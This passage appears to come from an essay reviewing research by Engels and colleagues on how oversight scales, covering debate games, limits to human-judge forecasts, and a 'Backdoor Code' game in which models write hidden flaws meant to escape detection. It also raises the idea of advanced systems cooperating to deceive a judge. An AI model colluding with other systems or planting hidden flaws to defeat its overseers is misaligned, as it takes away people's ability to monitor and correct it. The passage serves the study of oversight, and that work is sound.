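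The trends in debate were more encouraging than that figure. Judges with greater general ability usually did better, while stronger debaters were no better at defeating oversight, presumably because their opponents were equally strong. If the same held for human judges, their accuracy would not have to fall as debaters improved. But Engels and colleagues assume that the debaters really oppose each other, and advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

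These estimates are a weak basis for predicting how well human overseers will do. Every overseer tested was a language model, and the general ratings came from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. Human evaluators have no such rating, and a single number would describe them badly, since a person may be much worse than a model at recalling facts but better at noticing a suspicious motive. The estimates also assume that the linear trends continue and that the steps in a chain are independent, but real overseers could inherit each other's mistakes.

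An overseer can also fail in these games without having judged badly. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because they were better at writing hidden flaws that worked. Working flaws from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection than those from weaker ones. Many of the flaws were also simple enough that they would have been obvious to people. A forecast for human oversight would need the same kind of curve for human judges, measured on tasks where the AI's advantage varies and the answers come from a source more reliable than the judges.
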